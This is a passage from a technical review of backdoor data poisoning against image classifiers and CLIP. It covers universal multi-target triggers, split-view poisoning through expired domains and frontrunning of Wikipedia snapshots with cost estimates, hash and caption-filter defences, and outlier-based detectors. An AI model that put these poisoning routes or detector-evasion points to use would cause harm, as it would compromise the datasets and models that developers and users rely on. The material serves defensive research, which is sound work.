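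Attack success varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median class had an attack success rate of 98%, but the lowest rate was 0%, and it was still 0% with 5,000. The attack is "universal" in its aim, but it failed on a few classes. Shared codes may explain some of these failures.

### Poisoning one class to reach another

Schneider and colleagues call the effect behind these results inter-class poison transferability. For two sets of classes $A$ and $B$ with no class in common, it means that

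$$
\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}_a\uparrow\;\Longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathrm{ASR}_b\uparrow
$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the attack success rate for target class $a$. In words, if the attack gets better on the classes in $A$, it also gets better on those in $B$.

An experiment on ImageNet tested whether poisoning some classes makes a backdoor more effective against others. The researchers poisoned exactly one image in each of 100 classes, then added more and more poisoned images to the other 900. The attack's average success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, although those classes received no more poisoned images. When each class had a separate random trigger, extra poison in the 900 made no difference to the 100.

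The attacker doesn't need many helping classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate on $B$ was 72.8% when the attacker spread the rest of the poison over 900 classes and 67.7% when they put it in 100, with 45 poisoned images in each.

This weakens the case for carefully checking only the sensitive classes. An attacker could put nearly all the poisoned images into mushrooms and furniture and still reach "stop sign" with one image in that class. However, each of the 100 classes in $B$ contained one poisoned image, so the experiments don't show that the attack can reach a class the defender has cleaned completely.

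### Six thousand classes at 0.15%

The quoted claim is that the attack controls models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data. It comes from experiments on three larger datasets, built from the biggest classes of ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of the usual ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues put 12,000 poisoned images in each dataset and trained a ResNet-101, a deeper network than they had used before. They used CLIP as the surrogate.

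| Classes | Training images | Poison rate | Poisoned images per class | Shared code | Separate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,024,392 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5,513,146 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7,804,447 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The poison rate in the headline is correct, since 12,000 out of 7.8 million is 0.15%. The word "controls" overstates the result, because the attack fails more often than it succeeds. Still, guessing among 6,000 classes would succeed about 0.02% of the time, so the model had clearly learned the code. The 4,000-class result is more impressive because the attack succeeded over 90% of the time with three images per class, while separate triggers had no effect.

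Schneider and colleagues expect that the attack would need to poison a smaller share of a larger dataset, such as LAION-5B. Their results are mixed. With about 0.4% of the data poisoned, the attack did slightly better on 2,000 classes than on 1,000. With about 0.15% poisoned, success fell from 80.1% on 1,000 classes to 47.31% on 6,000. The network and the surrogate changed between the two sets of experiments, and the code stayed at 30 bits while the number of classes grew sixfold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

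How many more poisoned images the universal attack needs than a single-target attack depends on which single-target attack it is compared with. Schneider and colleagues say that most attacks poison over 0.1% of a dataset to reach one class. On ImageNet that is about 1,280 images, so the 2,000 that the universal attack uses to reach all thousand classes is the "slight increase" they describe. Huang and colleagues give a higher usual range for supervised attacks, 1% to 10%. But Chen and colleagues' glasses attack, also supervised, needed only about 0.01%.

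The single-target attack on CLIP by Carlini and Terzis also used 0.01%, or 300 images in 3 million, and succeeded about half the time. The 6,000-class attack had a similar success rate but used 0.15%, or 12,000 images. That is only two images per target class, which makes it more efficient for an attacker who wants thousands of targets, but an attacker who wants just one would need far fewer images with the single-target attack. At the same 0.15% share, an attacker would need 600,000 of the 400 million images in CLIP's training set, or almost 8.8 million images in LAION-5B.

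### From labels to captions

These attacks all targeted supervised classifiers, and the attacker could change any training label. CLIP's training set was about 50 times larger than the 6,000-class set that Schneider and colleagues describe as web-scale.

Someone who controls listed web addresses but cannot change labels can make the same false pairs by changing the pictures, for example by serving a picture of a bus that carries the code for "apple" where the caption mentions an apple. Schneider and colleagues argue that their attack suits such a person, whose images are scattered over many classes with too few in any one for an ordinary backdoor. Their attack can use every image, whatever its caption says.

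A bigger obstacle is that CLIP has no fixed list of classes, only the descriptions its user types after training. This could help the attacker. The bits of the code stand for directions in an embedding space, and in the paper's overview of the attack, the attacker computes the trigger for a target from CLIP's embedding of its name. An attacker could therefore, in principle, compute a trigger for a word that appears in none of the poisoned captions. But the lack of fixed classes could also defeat the attack, because the text encoder might absorb some of the false pairs, and moving an image's embedding near the right description among thousands takes more precision than moving it near "banana". Schneider and colleagues trained every victim model from scratch and left attacks on the fine-tuning of models such as CLIP for later research.

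### Later attacks with many targets

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) had already described a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any target class, but its attacker trains the trigger generator and the victim's model together. Someone who only posts images can't do that. Schneider and colleagues' claim in their 2023 paper to be first therefore holds for attacks that work through the data alone.

The closest follow-up is by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*. They start from the same kind of code and use a graph network, a model that passes information between linked items, to turn it into faint noise that a person should not notice. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time at a poison rate of 0.16% and 93.8% at 0.62%. (The abstract gives 91.3% at "as low as 0.16%", but in the paper's tables that figure belongs to 0.62%.) They compare this with the 2023 overlay,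 which succeeded 0.4% of the time at the lower rate. The 2023 patch succeeded 80.1% of the time at that rate, so hiding the trigger still makes the attack less effective.

Their experiments give the best further evidence for transfer between classes. When they removed all links between classes from the graph, attack success at one visibility setting fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. Too many links also lowered it, to 77.6%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to transfer between, poisoning 0.16% of the images gave 23.3% success, even though that meant eight poisoned images per class, against two on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 differs in other ways, notably its much smaller images, but the result is what the theory predicts.

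On a vision transformer, the attack by Lin and colleagues succeeded only 5.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, rising to 75.4% at 0.62%. Their figures for the 2023 attack match the original paper's exactly, so they may have copied them. If they did, the 2023 result still hasn't been independently checked.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, took the opposite approach by keeping the triggers apart. Each class gets its own small block of the picture in one of the three colour channels, with space around it. They criticise the 2023 attack for needing precise knowledge of the victim's model, although that attack needs only a surrogate model. Their own design is limited by the space available in the picture. By their layout rule, 1,000 classes on a picture 224 pixels wide leave blocks 5 pixels across, and 6,000 classes leave blocks 2 pixels across.

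Other recent work has used fewer classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) improved attacks with several targets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, all much smaller than ImageNet. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the fine-tuning of models that answer questions about pictures, and found that triggers interfered with one another. One older method succeeded 89.2% of the time with a single target but 24.8% with four, mostly because the model gave the answer belonging to a different trigger. Triggers optimised to stay distinct raised four-target success to 99.0%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 result, where triggers overlapped by design and only as far as their classes resembled each other. But it suggests that transfer has to be engineered, and that carelessly chosen triggers can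 interfere with one another instead.

Most backdoor research on CLIP has used a single target. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes it as standard practice to build poisoned captions from templates around one target class. *BadCLIP++* (2026) makes a CLIP backdoor harder to detect and more resistant to removal by fine-tuning, but it also has only one target, and its attacker controls the training. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a universal backdoor planted in CLIP through its training data, or repeated the 6,000-class experiment on anything larger.

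## Collecting the images: expired domains and hash checks

Every backdoor described so far requires the attacker's pictures to end up in a training set. Posting pictures and hoping that a scraper keeps them is unreliable, because filters like LAION's discard most of the pictures they process. Carlini and colleagues, who ran the LAION-400M training trial, worked out a more reliable method, in which the attacker takes over some of the web addresses listed in a dataset that is already public.

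### A fixed list of changing pictures

A URL-list dataset, such as LAION-5B, is published as pairs of a web address $u_i$ and a caption $c_i$. The maintainer views the picture at $u_i$ at time $t_i$, and a trainer downloads whatever the server returns at a later time $t_i'$. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the picture between these times, so the maintainer and the trainer see different versions of the dataset.

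Maintainers publish lists of image addresses to avoid the cost of storing the pictures and the legal trouble of distributing other people's photographs. The practice continued after LAION-5B with CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from 2023 that is also a table of addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who wants the images has to scrape the web for them.

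The easiest way to take over an image's address is to register its domain name (the "example.com" part) after it expires. The holder of a domain pays a regular fee, and when the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and answer requests for the old pictures with new ones. The attacker doesn't need to know when a trainer will download the images, because every download after the takeover gets the new pictures. Criminals already use lapsed domains in other ways, for example by buying the names of defunct banks. An attacker could also break into a website or tamper with unencrypted traffic, but Carlini and colleagues measured only lapsed domains.

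### What sixty dollars buys

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in each list, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale from a registrar, a company that rents out domain names, and left out those a speculator already held. The table shows five of the datasets. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces, COYO-700M is a set of captioned web images like LAION's, and LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B. The last column is the dataset's size multiplied by the share for sale.

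| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | For sale within $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
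| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse. COYO-700M is an exception, since it came out four years after Conceptual Captions but has a larger expired share.

Trainers who download a list as soon as it appears are exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before the release.

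At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 images. That matches the higher of the two estimates for backdooring a CLIP-sized dataset, so cost is not much of an obstacle to getting enough images.

Getting the right captions is harder, because the new owner of a domain can change only the pictures. The $60 figure is for buying the domains with the most images per dollar, whatever their captions, so it would cover enough pictures but probably not a working backdoor with a single target. A backdoor aimed at "basketball", for example, needs captions that mention basketball. A $1,000 budget was enough to get the captions for all ten classes in the LAION-400M trial, but getting 40,000 for one class would presumably cost far more, if lapsed domains even have that many.

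### Counting the downloads

The attack reaches only people who download the pictures after the takeover. Many of these lists were years old, and their users might have been sharing old copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the pictures, Carlini and colleagues bought, for each of ten datasets, the three lapsed domains that hosted the most listed images and three more at random. They logged every request for a year from August 2022 and answered each request for a picture with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

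The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. Carlini and colleagues counted an internet address as a downloader of a dataset only if it passed two tests:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each domain.
- At least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in the dataset.

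The first test removes crawlers that happen upon a few of the pictures, and the second removes those that fetch everything on a site. For Conceptual Captions, the two tests cut 2,401 IP addresses to 64. A plot of the requests for Conceptual 12M supports the method, because it shows that most downloaders asked for pictures in the order of the published list. That order is random, so they were very likely downloading the dataset.

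Carlini and colleagues report that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months. The true number was probably higher, because downloads spread over several IP addresses fail the first test, as do downloads of a subset. Most people download only a subset of the largest lists, which may be why they counted only about 7 downloads a month for LAION-2B-en, compared with 29 for Conceptual Captions.

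The counts are now more than three years old. Hong and colleagues give a newer figure of 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and related datasets from the hosting site Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the newer one counts downloads of the tables of image addresses, and some users may have fetched a table without fetching the images.

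### The search for past attacks

Anyone could have done this for years before the paper appeared, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of it by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions and checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. Comparing how the images looked flagged one domain, which belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing the files exactly flagged two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the domain lapse briefly and had re-encoded the images.

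Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, although that search was much weaker. Nobody had kept the original files, so they compared CLIP embeddings of the pictures. By April 2022, five months after release, 175 million images had changed by this measure, over 40% of the list, and 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. They could easily have missed an attack spread thinly over small domains. They might also have missed a clean-label attack that left each picture in place and added a small patch, since the patch might barely change the embedding. The comparison also ended in August 2022, before the method was public. It is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack by then, but weak evidence about the years since.

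### Frontrunning a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning requires control of an address for only a few minutes, just before somebody takes a permanent copy, whereas split-view poisoning requires it for as long as people keep downloading. Wikipedia is the main example of frontrunning. Anyone can edit it and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that gets into one of its regular snapshots stays there, and many training sets come from snapshots. The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through the articles in numerical order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. From the speed at which editors had reverted past edits, they estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. They made no edits to test this, and limits on how fast one person can edit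 would lower the figure. The estimate also concerns article text, so it is only a rough guide to the risk for pictures. To make the attack harder, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time.

### Checking each picture against its hash

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a fingerprint of every picture. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ from the picture $x_i$ as first downloaded and adds it to the list. The trainer downloads $x_i'$ from the same address and keeps it only if

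$$
H(x_i') = h_i .
$$

Someone who takes over the address later can pass this check only by serving the original file.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the attack reveals no new weakness because it works only where hash checks, a standard protection, are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that they were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Only two datasets in their original survey came with cryptographic hashes: PubFig and FaceScrub, both sets of face images. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The reviewer was right that the defence was well known, but its rare use matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a dataset.

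Strict checking has a high price. Any change to a file changes its hash, even if the owner of the website has only resized the picture or uploaded a sharper copy. Carlini and colleagues still had the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018 and compared them with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check therefore keeps

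$$
\frac{1.1}{3.3}\approx 33\%\ \text{of the original set, or}\quad \frac{1.1}{2.9}\approx 38\%\ \text{of what is still online.}
$$

The other 1.8 million images had changed, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in this dataset, so a trainer who checked hashes would discard 1.8 million images to be sure of excluding a few thousand. When Carlini and colleagues told LAION about the problem, LAION made hashes optional for LAION-400M because many users would rather have the more accurate model.

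A recent test on documents gave a similar result. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection from German academic websites, also published as a list of addresses. In a sample download in August 2026, 56% of the PDFs retrieved were identical to the archived versions. These matches made up only 23% of all the PDFs on the sampled list, because many were no longer available. A trainer who accepts only exact matches should expect to lose well over half of an ageing list.

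Some of this loss seems avoidable. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for changed pictures on domains that had also changed owner. A collector could filter on the same two signs, requiring an exact match only where the domain has changed hands since the maintainer's visit. This would probably keep most of the 1.8 million changed pictures, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying the domain. None of the work discussed here measures how well such a filter would perform.

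### Perceptual hashes, stored copies and agreement between sites

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same value or a close one. Applied to Conceptual Captions, it would keep many of the 1.8 million changed images. It tolerates accidental changes but does not stop an adversary. The hash function and the value the attacker has to match are both public, and several research teams have shown that someone can alter an unrelated picture until it has the required perceptual hash. In a clean-label attack, even that may be unnecessary, because the attacker can keep the original picture and add a patch covering half a percent of its area. Perceptual hashes are meant to ignore small differences of this sort.

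If a dataset's maintainers host the images themselves, every trainer gets the same files, and nobody can change them by buying an expired domain. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do this because they understand all of its images to be in the public domain. Hosting also keeps images available when the original web pages disappear. The maintainers cite a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. But the dataset has only about 12 million images, roughly a thirtieth as many as LAION-400M. For larger scrapes, copyright and privacy are bigger obstacles than disk space, since all of LAION-5B takes up about 240 terabytes once the images have been shrunk. A trainer can still keep a private copy of its own download, which at least stops the images from changing between training runs.

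**Agreement between sites.** A trainer can require each picture and caption to appear together on many websites, so that an attacker has to control many of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for raw web crawls, where no maintainer has viewed the pictures, so there is no trusted version to hash. They don't estimate how much data the rule would discard. It would remove every photograph that appears on only one site, which might well be most of the useful variety in a scrape. The trainer would also have to count appearances before removing duplicates.

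### Poison already present when the list is made

None of these checks helps if the picture was already malicious when the maintainer first downloaded it. The hash then matches the attacker's file, and a stored copy preserves that file. An attacker who acts this early can also write the captions, but can't be sure that the maintainer will include their pages.

Lapsed domains can cause this too. CommonPool's curators took addresses from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022 but downloaded the pictures only when they built the dataset, so some addresses were already years old. If somebody had taken over a domain before the download, the hash in CommonPool matches the new owner's picture.

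Strict hash checking could make poisoned images more effective if they were in the dataset from the start, because the attacker has no reason to alter them and they will pass the check. Suppose Conceptual Captions originally contained 75 such images. A check that cuts the set from 3.3 million images to 1.1 million would keep all 75, tripling the poison rate from 0.0023% to 0.0068%. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, 75 poisoned images produced a weaker backdoor in 2 or 3 million images than in 1 million, so the check might strengthen the backdoor by removing other images. Nobody seems to have tested this. The risk is a reason to replace discarded images where possible, and not to treat a dataset as clean because every hash matches.

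### Hashes and downloaders in 2026

More image datasets ship hashes now than in 2022, largely because Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers.

| Dataset | Means of checking the pictures |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M | SHA-256, since the disclosure |
| LAION-400M | SHA-256, optional, since the disclosure |
| LAION-2B-en and the other two parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, since the disclosure |
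| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 from the start |
| Public Domain 12M | The maintainers store the pictures |
| MMC4-FF, OBELISC (pictures within web pages) | None in Carlini and colleagues' survey |

The documentation for CommonPool, in *DataComp* (2023), labels the hash column "Safeguard for data poisoning". MMC4-FF and OBELISC, released the same year but after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, had no such column. It is also worth checking what a hash covers, because LAION once released a version of LAION-5B with hashes of the address and caption text, which do not protect the picture.

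Published hashes protect a trainer only if the download software checks the pictures against them. Most people use a free program called img2dataset, which probably accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check SHA-256 hashes during download. As of October 2026, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every picture, but compares it with the published one only if the user turns on `verify_hash`. A trainer who accepts the defaults is unprotected, even with a dataset like CommonPool. Two trainers can still compare their stored hashes later to see whether they received the same files.

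The example command in the documentation uses the MD5 hash. Researchers have known for two decades how to make two different files with the same MD5 value, so an attacker who supplied the original picture could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one that both pass the hash check. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

No newer survey seems to have repeated the 2022 count of lapsed domains. The closest figure comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), for which Oh, Park and colleagues downloaded images from a DataComp list to recaption them. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million addresses and retrieved a file from 76.1%. Another 2.9%, or 10.9 million, failed because the domain name could not be found. That share is about twice the expired share of COYO-700M in 2022 and ten times that of LAION-2B-en. The measurements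 aren't equivalent, because Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups and then checked whether the name was for sale. A single failure may only mean that the lookup service was overloaded, which is common in downloads of this size. Still, the figure gives no reason to think that exposure has fallen.

### Official guidance

Official security advice began to cover split-view and frontrunning poisoning in May 2025, with the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency produced it jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced the guidance on 22 May in an alert, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance is mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and has no legal force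 of its own.

The agencies treat both attacks as viable threats even from people with few resources, and take their cost figures from Carlini and colleagues. For datasets like LAION's, they recommend that the maintainer

- publish a cryptographic hash for every item,
- download the data again from time to time to look for changes,
- remove or review anything that has changed, and
- certify that, to the best of its ability, the dataset contained nothing malicious on publication.

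Trainers should check every hash during the download and discard whatever fails.

This is sound advice for a new dataset, since publishing hashes takes the maintainer little work and a trainer who downloads early will lose few pictures. It is much harder to follow for an old one. The agencies don't say how much data the check would discard, but for Conceptual Captions it was 62% of what remained online. Reviewing the changes would have meant looking at 1.8 million pictures. Repeated downloads by the maintainer can also miss a changed file, because a website can send one file to the maintainer and another to everyone else.

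For raw web crawls, the agencies recommend using content only when different sites agree on it, and they advise organisations that lack the resources to vet such data not to use it for now. A small team could follow this advice by training on a stored collection such as Public Domain 12M. No stored public-domain collection is big enough for a team that needs hundreds of millions of pictures, so that team would have to check the pictures themselves for poisoning.

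## Finding poisoned images in the dataset

Nobody can look through hundreds of millions of pictures, so most published detectors rely on a model trained on the suspect data, poison included. They flag pictures that the model represents or learns differently from the rest. The model has to learn the backdoor first, because the trigger barely shows in the pixels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested its detector on raw pictures and found the signal too weak to detect.

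### Detectors for labelled data

Tran and colleagues go through the training set one label at a time. For all the pictures labelled "bird", say, they take the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of each picture, a list of numbers from one of its later layers. They subtract the average $\bar R$ and find the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most. Each picture's score is

$$
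\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .
$$

If some of the "birds" are really planes with a trigger, the network has learned to represent the trigger strongly. The vector $v$ therefore tends to point from the real birds towards the planes, and the planes get the highest scores. The trainer removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and retrains from scratch. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor. The method often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger barely more than a clean network did.

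The theory behind the method shows why it needs a lot of poison. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images under one label, and let $\sigma$ be the largest spread of either group, real or poisoned, in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if their averages are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. That distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the images are poisoned and about $245\sigma$ when 0.01% are. The method can work without this guarantee, but rarer poison has to lie further from the real images.

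Searching a dataset one label at a time raises $\varepsilon$, the fraction of the searched images that are poisoned. For example, 500 poisoned images are 1% of CIFAR-10 but about a tenth of the images under the target label. Captioned web data has no class labels, so $\varepsilon$ falls to the poison rate of the whole dataset. A universal backdoor, which targets every class, would presumably make $\varepsilon$ low even in labelled data, since two poisoned images in an ImageNet class of about 1,280 are only 0.16%.

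Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also work label by label. They compress the output of the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers per picture, then use the k-means algorithm to sort the pictures into two groups. An unusually small group suggests poisoning, because in their digit experiments a label with 15% poison split into groups of 15% and 85%, while the smaller group in a clean label held at least 30% of the pictures.

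The method separated poisoned digits from real ones almost perfectly when 10% to 33% of a label's images were poisoned. On traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target label's images, so they could not test the method at those rates. K-means always splits a label's images into two groups, and if only a handful among thousands were poisoned, it would probably split them by some ordinary difference, such as the background.

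Other attacks were harder to detect even at high poisoning rates. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures mostly failed to detect poisoned images with true labels, although 100 of the 800 images in the class were poisoned and the search was limited to that class. The method flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Tran and colleagues detected single-pixel triggers, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes another clustering method that separates such small triggers poorly. Spectral signatures are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them, still one class at a time, in federated learning, where participants train a model together without pooling their data.

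### Pictures that are learned too quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL), instead identify poisoned images by how quickly a model learns them, since a trigger such as a checkerboard is much easier to learn than the appearance of a cat. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images in every case, and for six of the attacks their loss was almost zero after two passes through the data.

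This seems to contradict the test by Turner and colleagues, in which the poisoned pictures had some of the highest losses. The results differ because Turner and colleagues ranked the pictures with a classifier trained only on clean ones. That classifier had never learned the trigger, so it gave the false labels low probability.

ABL is partly a detector and partly a way of training. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it pushes a picture's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. Ordinary pictures stay near that level, while many poisoned ones fall through it. ABL then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, $\hat D_b$, and trains on the rest, $\hat D_c$, while deliberately raising the loss on the 1%:

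$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]
$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. The second term makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence.

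Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) can leave most of the poisoned images in the dataset, because unlearning a few examples of a trigger weakens that trigger in every image. This works if the 1% of the data that ABL sets aside for unlearning is mostly poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.01%, at least 99% of that set would be clean images even if ABL ranked every image perfectly, and the model would mainly unlearn those. ABL also takes advantage of the backdoor having one target class.

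Li and colleagues tested the two older detectors on the same task of isolating 1% of CIFAR-10. Both did well against two attacks and badly against four others, which Li and colleagues attributed to complex triggers that cover the whole picture. So even with labels and 10% of the images poisoned, how well the older methods worked depended on the kind of trigger.

### Duplicates and captions that do not fit

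Dataset builders often remove duplicate images and images that match their captions poorly, for reasons unrelated to security. Removing duplicates should stop the simplest targeted poisoning. In the LAION-400M trial, for example, Carlini and colleagues put the same image at 1,000 web addresses, and a trainer who removed duplicates would have kept only one copy. Removing duplicates should do little against a backdoor, because the poisoned images are different photographs that share only a small patch.

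A filter that checks whether captions match their images should remove a picture of a bus captioned "banana", provided it is run on the images the trainer downloads. LAION calculated its similarity scores from the images it downloaded, so if an attacker later replaces an image, the new one keeps the old one's score unless the trainer recalculates it. Even recalculated scores won't catch clean-label poison, because its captions match its images. The filtering model must also be clean. A CLIP model with the same backdoor would score a picture of a bus with a checkerboard on it as an excellent match for "banana", and the filter would keep it.

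*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on poisoned fashion data, using a public CLIP model to score how well captions fit their images. The scores of clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. Caption fit is therefore not enough to catch all poisoned examples. The result is weak evidence about cruder poison, though, because the attack's target was related in meaning to the trigger word, which makes the poison unusually hard to spot.

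### Measuring the space around a picture

Huang and colleagues found a method that needs no labels and benefits from a low poison rate. Their starting point was that CLIP places pictures with a trigger in a sparsely populated part of the embedding space. The trainer

1. trains CLIP on the suspect dataset in the usual way,
2. draws 2,048 pairs at random and computes the embeddings of their pictures and captions,
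3. scores each picture by how far it lies from its nearest neighbours among the other embeddings in the batch, and
4. repeats this until every picture has a score, discards the highest scorers and trains a new model on the rest.

The simplest score is $k\text{-dist}(q)$, the distance from a picture's embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned pictures on average. A poisoned picture is the only poisoned one in its batch about 81% of the time ($0.9999^{2047}\approx 0.81$), and there are almost never 16 others in the batch. So its 16th neighbour is a clean picture or a caption some distance away.

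A photograph of a rare subject can also have distant neighbours, so a large $k\text{-dist}$ may be innocent. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing a picture's $k\text{-dist}$ with those of its neighbours:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A score near 1 means that $q$ has about as much space around it as its neighbours have, and a much higher score marks an outlier.

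Suppose five embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k$ is 2. The two nearest neighbours of the point at 10 are those at 3 and 2, so its $k\text{-dist}$ is 8. The point at 3 has a $k\text{-dist}$ of 2 and the point at 2 has a $k\text{-dist}$ of 1. The outlier's score is

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_2(10)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{8}{2}+\tfrac{8}{1}\right)=6,
$$

while the point at 2 scores $\tfrac12(\tfrac11+\tfrac12)=0.75$. A rare but honest photograph might also have a $k\text{-dist}$ of 8, but if its neighbours do too, it scores only 1.

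**Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO)** corrects for the number of directions in which the data spread. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as much of a line but four times as much of a plane, so the same distance ratio implies a bigger difference in density when the data spread in more directions. DAO estimates the number of directions around each neighbour, called its local intrinsic dimensionality, and raises that neighbour's ratio to this power. If the dimensionality were 2 in the example above, the outlier's score would be $\tfrac12(4^2+8^2)=40$. SLOF is the special case in which the dimensionality is always 1.

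### How well the scores find poison

Huang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. A high AUC can be misleading when clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones by 10,000 to one, so the table also gives the share of clean pictures a trainer would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. All figures are for SLOF on Conceptual Captions.

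| Attack | ResNet-50, AUC | ResNet-50, clean pictures lost | ViT-B/16, AUC | ViT-B/16, clean pictures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Checkerboard, true captions | 97.10% | 11.23% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| Faint overlay | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.72% |
| Periodic pattern | 99.69% | 0.04% | 97.33% | 13.00% |
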